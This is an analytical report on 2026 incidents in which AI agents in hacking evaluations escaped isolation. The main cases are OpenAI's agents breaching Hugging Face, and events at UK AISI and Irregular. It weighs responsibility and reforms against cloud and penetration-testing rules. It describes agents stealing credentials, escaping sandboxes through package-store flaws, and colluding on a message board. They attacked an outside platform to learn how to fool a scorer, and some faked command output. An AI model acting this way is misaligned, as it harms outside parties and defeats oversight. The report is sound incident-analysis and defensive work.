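| Test design | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Checks that the instructions are correct and the intended solution works |

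These are the right changes, and the first matters most because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack in time. The institute has also been auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

The reforms also bring the hacking tests closer to the institute's own advice. Its sandboxing guidelines already recommended fitting the isolation to the design of each evaluation, and it had published software to do this in August 2025. In spring 2026 it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and described an agent that had worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it. The danger that materialised in July was different. No agent tried to break out or attack the institute's systems, because the institute had already given the agents a way to reach outside systems over the internet.

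So far, the main assessment of the reforms has come from the institute itself. In August it announced that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still discussing the scope. Järviniemi and colleagues later wrote that the institute was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR. As of November 25, the institute's list of publications did not include the review. The review is separate from METR's investigation for Anthropic, which concerns the incidents at Irregular.

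The institute can give METR the host's own records, which Anthropic could not provide in the Irregular case. These would include the network settings, the faulty prompts and the discussions in which staff decided that open access was an acceptable risk. METR's review can explain more about the institute's decisions, as opposed to the model's, if "relevant access" includes these records.

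## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a developer's own test that reached an outside platform

OpenAI used its own machines to run the test that reached Hugging Face, so there was no outside host it could partly blame, as there was in the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no reason to expect an attack from it.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks written by outside researchers. Those researchers had no part in running the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers and given the agents no direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could go online to fetch packages, and the agents found flaws in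 it that let them go online too.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Warnings in May, June and July

In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Investigators later found that agents had also used leaked Hugging Face access tokens on May 26 to create material on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. But if OpenAI had followed up the team's observations with a search at the time, it could have sent Hugging Face a list of tokens to cancel more than six weeks before the attack.

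On June 27 a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI's report doesn't explain that advice. Perhaps the scanning looked normal for a hacking test, a difficulty Irregular described with its own logs. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's network, not the software OpenAI had assigned them to attack, so a responder who knew the test's scope could have recognised that the scanning was outside it.

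The agents carried on until their traffic crashed Artifactory on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and set up a clean copy. Hacking tests restarted on July 7, and just after midnight UTC an agent was on the public internet again.

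The leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. So the responders treated the problem as a single flaw in one piece of software. They might have waited longer to restart if they had known that agents were teaching one another how to escape.

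OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June 27 decision is open to criticism even without much hindsight, because the responders already knew what the agents were doing.

### One attack, two investigations

For a week after the intrusion, the two companies investigated separately, and neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

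| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Does not notice the intrusion | Detects the intruder and cuts off its access |
| July 16 | Learns of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement | Announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 17 | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Still does not know the source |
| July 19 | Receives an alert about agents attacking its own systems and starts stopping the tests | |
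| July 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Confirms that the credentials match those stolen from it |
| July 21 | Publishes its role | Comments in OpenAI's announcement |

During the intrusion, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

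In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days earlier. The alert also concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might not have discovered its role until Hugging Face traced the intrusion to it.

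Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) cite an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agent's behaviour well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI said at the time that the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. The timeline OpenAI published in August supports the report's main point.

Hugging Face may have been the first to have the decisive clue, the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory. When the companies shared findings on July 20, Hugging Face reported that the hostname had appeared in its own investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the hostname or recognised whose it was. If it already had the hostname on July 17, the two companies spoke that day without either realising that they were discussing OpenAI's own agents.

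### What Hugging Face did without knowing the source

Hugging Face had to assume that the intruder was hostile and might come back. It fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

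Hugging Face also had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the work because analysing an attack requires a model to read the attacker's commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the work took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not go to another company.

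At the time, Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without safeguards. It did not consider that a developer might have switched the safeguards off for a test, which is what had happened. The people investigating the attack were using models with the filters still on.

Loosening the filters for everyone would also help attackers, but a developer can lift them for particular investigators. When METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, later went to OpenAI's offices to examine the incident, the cyber classifiers hindered them too, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders, but only after the two companies had connected the incidents. Developers could approve large platforms in advance, so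 that the platforms don't have to apply during an attack.

### What a developer can hand over at once

A developer that discovers its agents in someone else's systems already has much of what the victim needs:

- *Attribution.* The developer can tell the platform that the intruder was probably a model under test, even before it is certain. OpenAI did so on July 20, about a day after its alert. Until then, Hugging Face was looking for an attacker with unknown motives who might still be active.
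- *Credentials to revoke.* OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, as Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also recounts. Sending the list was still worthwhile because a victim can't be sure it has found everything. The agents had shared stolen credentials on their message board, including 14 that belonged to Hugging Face users, so OpenAI could search there for more.
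- *Logs.* Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside machine and had to decipher many of the commands. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs.
- *A contact.* The platform needs to reach someone who knows about the test and can stop it. OpenAI's call on July 17 came from a customer worried about its own data, which was no help with this.
- *The state of the test and the data.* Only the developer can confirm that the agents have stopped and list the copies of stolen data on its systems. The agents had downloaded one private file of 731 MB into OpenAI's environment.

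Most of these can go out within hours, while the investigation continues. A provisional attribution could be wrong, but the developer can correct it, and the victim will have lost little by checking.

Logs take longer to share, because transcripts can contain a developer's secrets or other victims' data, but a victim shouldn't have to ask publicly for a record of what happened on its own servers. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported on July 27 that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was publicly asking for the agents' traces, along with $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. The next day OpenAI said that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem, but did not say whether it had provided the traces.

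The victim's logs are also useful to the developer. METR and Redwood found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had faked what a command did or returned. The fakes they found were small tests, but they show why a developer should check its transcripts against the victim's records before telling anyone exactly what its agents did.

### How Modal and JFrog heard

The agents launched the attack from a machine at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in, and the agents took it over on July 9. Modal says that its own platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached, and OpenAI agrees.

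On July 13 Hugging Face, the victim, contacted Modal to have the agents locked out of the customer's machine, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report by METR and Redwood (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to report. Hugging Face did not name the provider in its published timeline, and Reuters publicly identified it as Modal on July 28.

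That day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly, but gave no dates and did not say whether it or the services would tell the account holders. The account holders need to know most urgently, because anyone can use their public credentials. OpenAI was right to notify the services first, since they can replace the credentials and usually know how to reach their customers, but it should have asked them to confirm that the customers had been told.

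JFrog was in a different position because the agents had attacked its software on OpenAI's machines, not JFrog's own systems. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on July 6, one day after discovering the damage. Software companies have long had procedures for such warnings, and OpenAI has a written policy for reporting flaws to them. When OpenAI found that agents had broken into Artifactory, no comparable routine led it to look for victims outside the company.

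After the later attacks came to light, OpenAI reported further flaws, and JFrog released a fix for all its customers. JFrog protected its cloud customers itself, but customers who ran their own copies of the software, as OpenAI did, had to install the update. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security, and that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". It is unclear which event JFrog means. If it means the July 5 discovery, the agents still got out through other flaws on July 8. If it means the July 19 alert, the patch came after the intrusion at Hugging Face. Quick repairs protect other customers from a known flaw, but they can't make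 it safe to restart a test whose agents are good at finding unknown flaws.

### What a platform can reasonably do

The agents searched Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold material about their test. Platforms that store benchmarks should expect more of this, and some precautions are easy to take. The 14 user credentials came from a public dataset on Hugging Face, so the platform could scan public uploads for its own access tokens and cancel any it finds. Benchmark authors can keep answers and scoring code off public platforms, or encrypt them and store the key elsewhere. Restricting access to approved users is weaker protection, because agents requested access to restricted datasets and, in a few cases, got it.

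But hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' interest in Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. One of the leading agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the exercise's targets, although there was no evidence that they did. Removing material from a platform can't protect it from agents that mistakenly believe it holds something they want.

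Platforms therefore have more reason to treat every upload as potentially hostile. The agents got in through datasets that Hugging Face's production servers processed automatically. Hugging Face has closed those routes and tightened the controls on its computing clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

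A company that hosts other people's sandboxes has less control, because its customers decide what to put online. By default, Modal does not expose a sandbox without a login. It advises customers who do expose one to require authentication, limit outgoing connections and treat any code they receive as untrusted. Modal could also look for public applications that run anyone's code and warn their owners. Blocking them all would go too far, because some customers offer these deliberately. But a customer who exposed one by accident would welcome the warning.

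It is fair to expect platforms to have these defences, which they need against human attackers anyway, but not to expect them to prepare for a particular developer's test without being told about it. Developers could give major platforms a list of the hostnames and addresses their tests use, and a phone number to call at any hour. With such a list, Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI immediately from the hostname in its investigation.

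### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

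The trouble began when agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI calculated that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

The agents then held back the flags they already had because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool this check. But OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those flags.

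Hugging Face had concluded, without seeing the agents' reasoning, that the agents came to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' explanation rests on better evidence, because they read the reasoning and the messages together. It also suggests that removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat.

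The attack also seems to have slowed before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited them back when they reported gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' original reasoning and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

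The investigators had deep access to the agents' behaviour, but with several limits. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case, they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and the scope of their investigation excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

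The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attacking agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of motive, though the quoted reasoning also supports those explanations.

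The investigators' agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, which is the biggest gap for the question of responsibility. They could explain why an agent attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff let the June run continue or restarted tests on July 7. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. No independent review of OpenAI's account of its own decisions has been published, and the company says it is still examining those decisions internally.

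OpenAI also did not publish the prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues report that the prompt instructed agents to use only one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. They don't quote it in full, so outsiders can't check its instructions on networks and third parties.

### OpenAI's new rules for responding

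OpenAI has changed its research network so that high-risk tests have no direct or indirect route to the live internet, with separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding network. It has also removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran. Its changes to incident response address the decisions of June and July more directly:

- Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
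- If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building tools to stop every run of a given test, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page.
- A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides on pauses, restarts and warnings to affected parties.

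In June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. The 30-minute rule is the most useful change because it stops a run unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, which the responders on June 27 could not have done.

The rule would also have helped on July 19. OpenAI received its alert at 12:03 UTC but did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

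OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, which did not happen on June 27.

The protocol is weakest on warning outsiders. It gives someone authority to coordinate warnings to affected parties "where appropriate", but does not list what a warning must contain. It also sets no deadline for telling a company that a test may have broken into its systems, although OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to decide whether to pause a test.

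## What cloud contracts and penetration-testing rules already settle

The companies in these incidents could have borrowed from two older sets of rules. Cloud providers publish which security duties are theirs and which are their customers'. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to hack their systems, agree in writing beforehand on what they may attack and when they must stop. These rules cover most of the questions that Anthropic and Irregular left open, except those about people outside the contract.

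### Who secures what in the cloud

The *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security between Amazon Web Services (AWS) and its customers. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networking and software that run its services (security "of" the cloud), and customers protect what they put on those services (security "in" the cloud).

The customer's responsibilities depend on the service. A customer of EC2 rents a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but may share its hardware with others. The customer has to update the operating system, secure its own applications and decide what traffic the AWS-supplied firewall allows. With managed services such as S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform. The customer still manages its data and decides who may use it.

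AWS and its customers share some duties. AWS patches its infrastructure, the customer patches the operating system on its rented machine, and each configures its own part. Misunderstandings seem most likely over these shared duties, because each party does part of the job and may assume the other has covered the rest.

Microsoft divides responsibility in a similar way. Open Exam Prep's study guide *2.1 Shared Responsibility Model* reproduces Microsoft's table of duties. The customer is responsible for network controls on rented machines, and Microsoft is responsible for them when it provides finished software. They share this responsibility on a platform service, where the customer typically supplies only the application.

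### The same open connection under each arrangement

Suppose that an agent's machine can reach the public internet when it shouldn't. The table applies the cloud model to that fault.

| | Rented machine | Platform service | Fully managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who closes the connection | Customer | Provider and customer, each for its own settings | Provider |
| Who checks that it is closed | Customer | Both | Provider, with evidence for the customer |
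| Who reports a failure | Customer | Depends on the contract | Provider tells the customer; the contract has to settle who tells outsiders |

Cloud providers have published clear answers for the first row and much vaguer ones for the last. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* advises a customer with a compromised machine to stop it immediately, look for the cause and notify affected users. Google leaves the investigation to the customer because it can't see what software is on the machine. The advice on notification covers the customer's own users but not a stranger whose database the machine has attacked.

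A stranger can complain to the cloud provider instead. According to an archived 2022 copy of AWS's *Penetration Testing*, AWS forwards the complaint to the customer, which must explain the root cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat. Hugging Face did something similar when it contacted Modal about the machine that was attacking it.

A developer that tests in Irregular's environment most resembles the customer of a fully managed service, because Irregular runs the machines and the network. If Irregular rents those machines from a cloud company, it is itself the customer in the first column. Irregular was responsible for closing the connection in either case.

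The developer still has to check the host's controls. AWS gives customers documentation of its controls so that they can verify them themselves. The equivalent for a test host would be a record of failed attempts to reach the internet from every machine in the exercise. Anthropic told Claude that it was offline, apparently without having seen such a record.

Much of the cloud companies' firewall advice concerns incoming traffic, so developers and hosts can't simply adopt it for hacking tests, where outsiders need protection from the machines running the test. Google, for example, warns customers against rules that let any address on the internet connect to their machines. A host could follow that advice exactly and still leave an agent free to connect outwards.

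### How penetration testers get permission

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends that the tester and the client agree on a written plan before every penetration test. For attacks that the client's policies forbid, they can use *rules of engagement*, which contain the same information and also authorise the tester to carry out those attacks.

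The guide includes a template for these rules, which cover:

- *Targets.* The rules list the addresses of the systems that the tester may attack, and separately list the systems that are off limits.
- *Actions.* The rules state which activities are forbidden, such as creating or changing files, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation".
- *Source addresses.* The client learns which machines the test will come from, so that its defenders can distinguish the test from a real attack.
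- *Contacts.* Each side names a main contact and a substitute, and the client supplies a list of whom to call in an emergency.
- *Stopping and restarting.* The parties define an incident, the conditions for halting the test and the process for resuming it, including whose approval the tester needs.
- *Signatures.* At least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management sign to confirm that they understand the limits.

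The owner of each system being tested has to consent. If some of the client's systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to agree in writing too. The same applies when several organisations share a machine. Lawyers for the two sides may add an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses, or a limit on liability. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest asking outside testers to accept some of the risk, including responsibility for damage to the client.

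Much of this would transfer easily to AI testing. Anthropic's prompts in the Irregular tests lacked a scope statement, which a list of permitted targets would have supplied. A rule on stopping and restarting would have required OpenAI to decide in advance who could let its June run continue and who could approve the restart on July 7. AI testers already keep better records than many human teams, because the harness logs every command automatically. Scarfone and colleagues had to recommend that human testers install a logging script.

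Under the guide, the tester and the client's contact are also supposed to meet and discuss any question about scope that comes up during a test. A human tester whose target had disappeared would probably call someone, but the Claude models that lost theirs had nobody to ask. A host could give agents a tool that pauses the run and sends a question to a person. Anthropic's replays of the research model suggest that agents would use it.

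### What the cloud platforms let customers test

A host that runs hacking tests on rented machines has to follow the cloud provider's rules, whatever it has agreed with the developer. The main platforms let customers hack their own systems without asking permission, but their rules for more unusual exercises differ.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penetration tests of the customer's own systems | No approval needed | No approval needed | No notice needed |
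| Extra permission | Capture-the-flag events, red-team exercises, malware tests, simulated phishing and large network stress tests | Third-party testers need the system owner's written authorisation | None listed for penetration tests |
| Banned | Testing AWS's own services or infrastructure outside the customer's account | Testing other people's systems, using their credentials, denial-of-service tests | Tests that affect other customers |

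AWS permits penetration tests against a customer's account and from it. But for "simulated events", which include capture-the-flag exercises, a customer must submit a request describing the plan, its risks and the desired outcome. Large network stress tests need at least 14 business days' notice. AWS probably wrote the capture-the-flag rule for human competitions, but a host that ran an AI hacking exercise on AWS would seem to need the same permission. This requirement is the closest any of the three platforms comes to reviewing such a test beforehand.

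AWS restricts testing more on services where it does more of the work. It bans customers from running penetration tests on Connect Customer, its managed customer-service product, because of the risk of damage. It permits simulated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, but its *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* requires an AWS partner company to run them.

Microsoft stopped requiring approval for penetration tests on Azure in June 2017, but customers still have to follow its rules of engagement. The rules apply even when a customer uses Azure machines to test systems hosted elsewhere. A third party needs explicit written permission from the owner of the target, and Microsoft won't grant it on the owner's behalf. Azure's monitoring may flag a legitimate test, and Microsoft can interrupt a test even if it follows the rules.

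Two of Microsoft's bans closely fit the 2026 incidents. Testers may not use other people's credentials, as OpenAI's agents and Gemini did, even if those credentials have leaked publicly. They also may not use Azure to deceive people into helping with an attack, as Mythos 5 tried to do to a software maintainer in UK AISI's test. Nothing public suggests that these tests ran on Azure. If they had, Microsoft could have suspended the account under its *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*. Those rules also make the customer responsible for damage to Microsoft's cloud and to other customers' data, but not for damage to third parties elsewhere.

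Azure's rules vary by region. Its service in China requires approval and at least seven days' notice for penetration tests, on the grounds that a test can be indistinguishable from a real attack.

The three companies' general rules do not appear to address an autonomous AI agent as the attacker. Microsoft's rules do cover AI systems as targets, encouraging testers to try to break through a system's restrictions but forbidding them to extract the model itself. They also require a human who breaks out of a shared container, a kind of sandbox, to report it immediately and go no further, which would also suit an agent.

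The lack of rules for agents probably makes little difference to who is responsible to the cloud provider. The customer agreed to the terms, and it would be odd if software running on its account could release the customer from them. The lack of rules matters more for preventing violations. A human tester can read the list of banned activities, but no platform's general rules seem to require customers to put that list in an agent's prompt or enforce it with a firewall.

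### Where the comparison fails

Penetration testing looks for weaknesses in a target that the client wants to protect from unnecessary damage. A capability test measures the attacker, and its target is a fictional company that the host will delete afterwards, so nobody minds if it is damaged. This may be why developers and hosts wrote such loose limits. The real companies that needed protecting weren't part of the exercise and had no say in those limits.

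An agent is also neither a customer nor an employee. Penetration testers read the rules, may sign them and could lose their jobs for ignoring them. An agent hasn't agreed to any rules, and neither the developer nor the host can discipline it. Written limits affect it only through the prompt, and the replays of Mythos 5 showed why the network must also enforce them.

Cloud companies usually make whoever can change a network's settings responsible for securing it. A developer testing in a host's environment may not even be able to see those settings. Customers of managed cloud services often can't either, but they buy a fairly standard product whose provider publishes evidence about its controls. A cyber range may be new for each round of tests, and a developer could learn little from last year's certificate about a network that the host's engineers built last week. The developer therefore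 needs evidence about the particular environment before the run.

The host has a similar problem with the model, because it has to judge how much isolation is enough, and that depends on what an often unreleased model can do. A cloud provider can keep its customers apart without knowing much about the software each one runs. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to vet outside testers for skill, experience and integrity, but when the tester is a new model, perhaps only the developer has the information needed to do so. Cloud contracts have no obvious equivalent of the warning that Anthropic could have sent UK AISI before its July test.

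The comparison is hardest to apply to outsiders, because penetration testing depends on the owner's consent. A developer and a host can agree to an attack on the host's machines, but they cannot authorise one on a third company's. An indemnity has the same limit, since it settles which of the two signatories pays for a loss but does not ensure that the company that suffered it is warned.

Legal protection for testers doesn't solve this either. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) pointed out that people who look for ordinary software flaws often have a *safe harbour*, a promise of legal protection for good-faith research, but that people who look for most other flaws in AI systems had none. The paper proposed extending this protection to them, which would help researchers who fear a lawsuit from the developer whose model they are testing. But a developer can make promises only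 for itself, so its safe harbour wouldn't protect an evaluator from legal action by a company that the model broke into.

### What published agreements contain

No developer appears to have published a complete contract with the host of a hacking test. The excerpts OpenAI released in 2025 cover confidentiality and publication.

NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* is a complete public template for a much safer kind of test, in which a developer lets NIST evaluate a text-based dialogue system. The developer keeps the system on its own servers, and NIST or a contractor runs the website through which people use it.

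Some terms of the NIST agreement would work for hacking tests. NIST remains responsible for its obligations even if it delegates them to a contractor, so a host with a similar clause couldn't blame the company it rents machines from. Both sides may record the conversations, so neither has to rely on the other for a copy. The developer can publish its own system's replies from the logs it keeps, and NIST can publish anonymised logs of the whole exchange.

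Other terms in the template also fall far short of what a hacking test needs. Either side can withdraw with 30 days' notice, but an agent that has reached the internet has to be stopped within minutes. The agreement also has no clause on isolating a network, reporting an incident or dealing with harm to outsiders. These omissions would be serious in a contract for a cyber range, though they are reasonable for ARIA, whose scenarios include planning meals and avoiding television spoilers.

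Proposals for future contracts have focused on protecting developers and giving evaluators enough access. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators should pass a security assessment before receiving access and tell the developer within a fixed number of hours of discovering a dangerous capability. Hosts need similar promises from developers. The developer could commit to a deadline for telling the host what it learns about its model, and the host to a deadline for reporting a fault in its network.

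*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) covers evaluators with deep access to a developer's systems and staff. It recommends clear access rights, so that the developer can't restrict a review halfway through, but warns that overly strict terms could stop evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. Strict terms could cause the same problem in a hacking test when someone notices a strange outbound connection and needs to follow it into the other company's logs.

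Of the existing proposals, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to the missing clause. It calls for a procedure, set in advance, for pausing a test, containing the agent, notifying people and preserving evidence. The procedure would divide responsibility between the developer and the vendor. To put this in a contract, the two companies would have to name who can stop a run without asking the other company and who will call the affected party.

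## Anthropic's rules for outside testers and the search for a common standard

On August 31, 2026, a month after disclosing the incidents at Irregular, Anthropic published practices for outside testers. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, which it also follows in its own tests. Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of these models after the incidents and restarted them with the practices in place.

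The practices apply in full to any partner that runs hacking tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Anthropic singles out these tests partly because the models lack the filters that normally block attacks. Hacking tests also reward an agent for persistence and finding creative ways round obstacles, and partners run them thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to turn up.

### What Anthropic asks of testers

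By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the partner should keep the API keys outside the sandbox, presumably so that an agent can't steal them. The partner should verify this setup before every evaluation, since a host may build a new network for each round of tests.

A partner can still ask for internet access. Anthropic will then work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

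Before the test, the partner should also have the model attack its own sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is meant to find escape routes that no engineer has thought of, such as the previously unknown flaws in a package store that let OpenAI's agents get online. Anthropic recommends probing at length, because an escape that happens once in a thousand attempts probably won't show up in ten.

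The probe should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the host leaves the original sandbox unchanged and puts another around it, an agent that finds an open connection will get through the inner sandbox and be stopped by the outer one, and the host will know that the inner one failed. Disconnecting the network for the probe and reconnecting it for the test would tell the host little about the connection the agent will actually have.

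The partner must also confirm that the task is solvable in principle. Anthropic's reason is that an agent whose target is offline, or whose task is impossible, will often look for another way to finish. Three of Anthropic's four incidents at Irregular began after Claude had failed at the exercise or lost its target.

Every prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. The partner should give its monitor the same information, so that it can distinguish attacks on the exercise's targets from attacks on outsiders' systems. Irregular had complained that ordinary tools flag both. The monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

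Anthropic's later research suggests a change to the monitoring rule. One of its monitors caught far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning. In other cases the reasoning reveals what an agent is doing, as with OpenAI's agents, which discussed their plans openly. A partner could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and end the run if either finds a violation.

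### Why boundaries should be instructions

Anthropic wants partners to write network boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In all four incidents at Irregular, Anthropic's own prompts had falsely claimed that the model had no internet access.

Falsely telling a model that it has no network access encourages it to treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise. The claim also forbids nothing, so a model that finds a connection may conclude that the prompt is mistaken, but it breaks no rule by using the connection. A prohibition applies whether or not the host has closed the network. Replays by Anthropic and UK AISI support this rule, because prohibitions changed the models' behaviour far more than evidence about their targets did.

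Anthropic's example wording could fail, though, if a model mistakes the real internet for a replica, because the model could decide that an instruction not to access the internet doesn't apply to a fake one. Anthropic's research model made this mistake after reasoning at length about what it saw. A list of permitted addresses avoids the problem because the model can check an address against the list without working out what is real. The practices also require partners to name the targets, and this list is probably more reliable than the instruction.

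Even a well-worded prompt can't replace a closed network. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Would the practices have prevented the incidents?

The table shows the estimated effect of each practice on its own, if the people running the test had followed it properly. OpenAI ran the test in the last row itself, so rules for outside hosts would not have applied, but the case still helps to check whether the practices address the right faults.

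| Incident | Verified isolation | Probing the sandbox | Solvable task | Explicit scope | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Prevented | Prevented | Little effect | Probably prevented | Shortened |
| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Prevented | Probably prevented | Unclear | Unclear | Prevented |
| Research model at Irregular | Prevented | Probably prevented | Little effect | Perhaps prevented | Probably prevented |
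| Early Opus 4.6 at Irregular | Prevented | Probably prevented | Little effect | Perhaps prevented | Shortened |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google models at Irregular | Prevented | Probably prevented | Unclear | Unclear | Shortened |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at UK AISI | Prevented only if the institute had kept the no-internet default | Little effect | Perhaps shortened | Perhaps prevented | Shortened |
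| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Prevented | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented | Little effect | Shortened |

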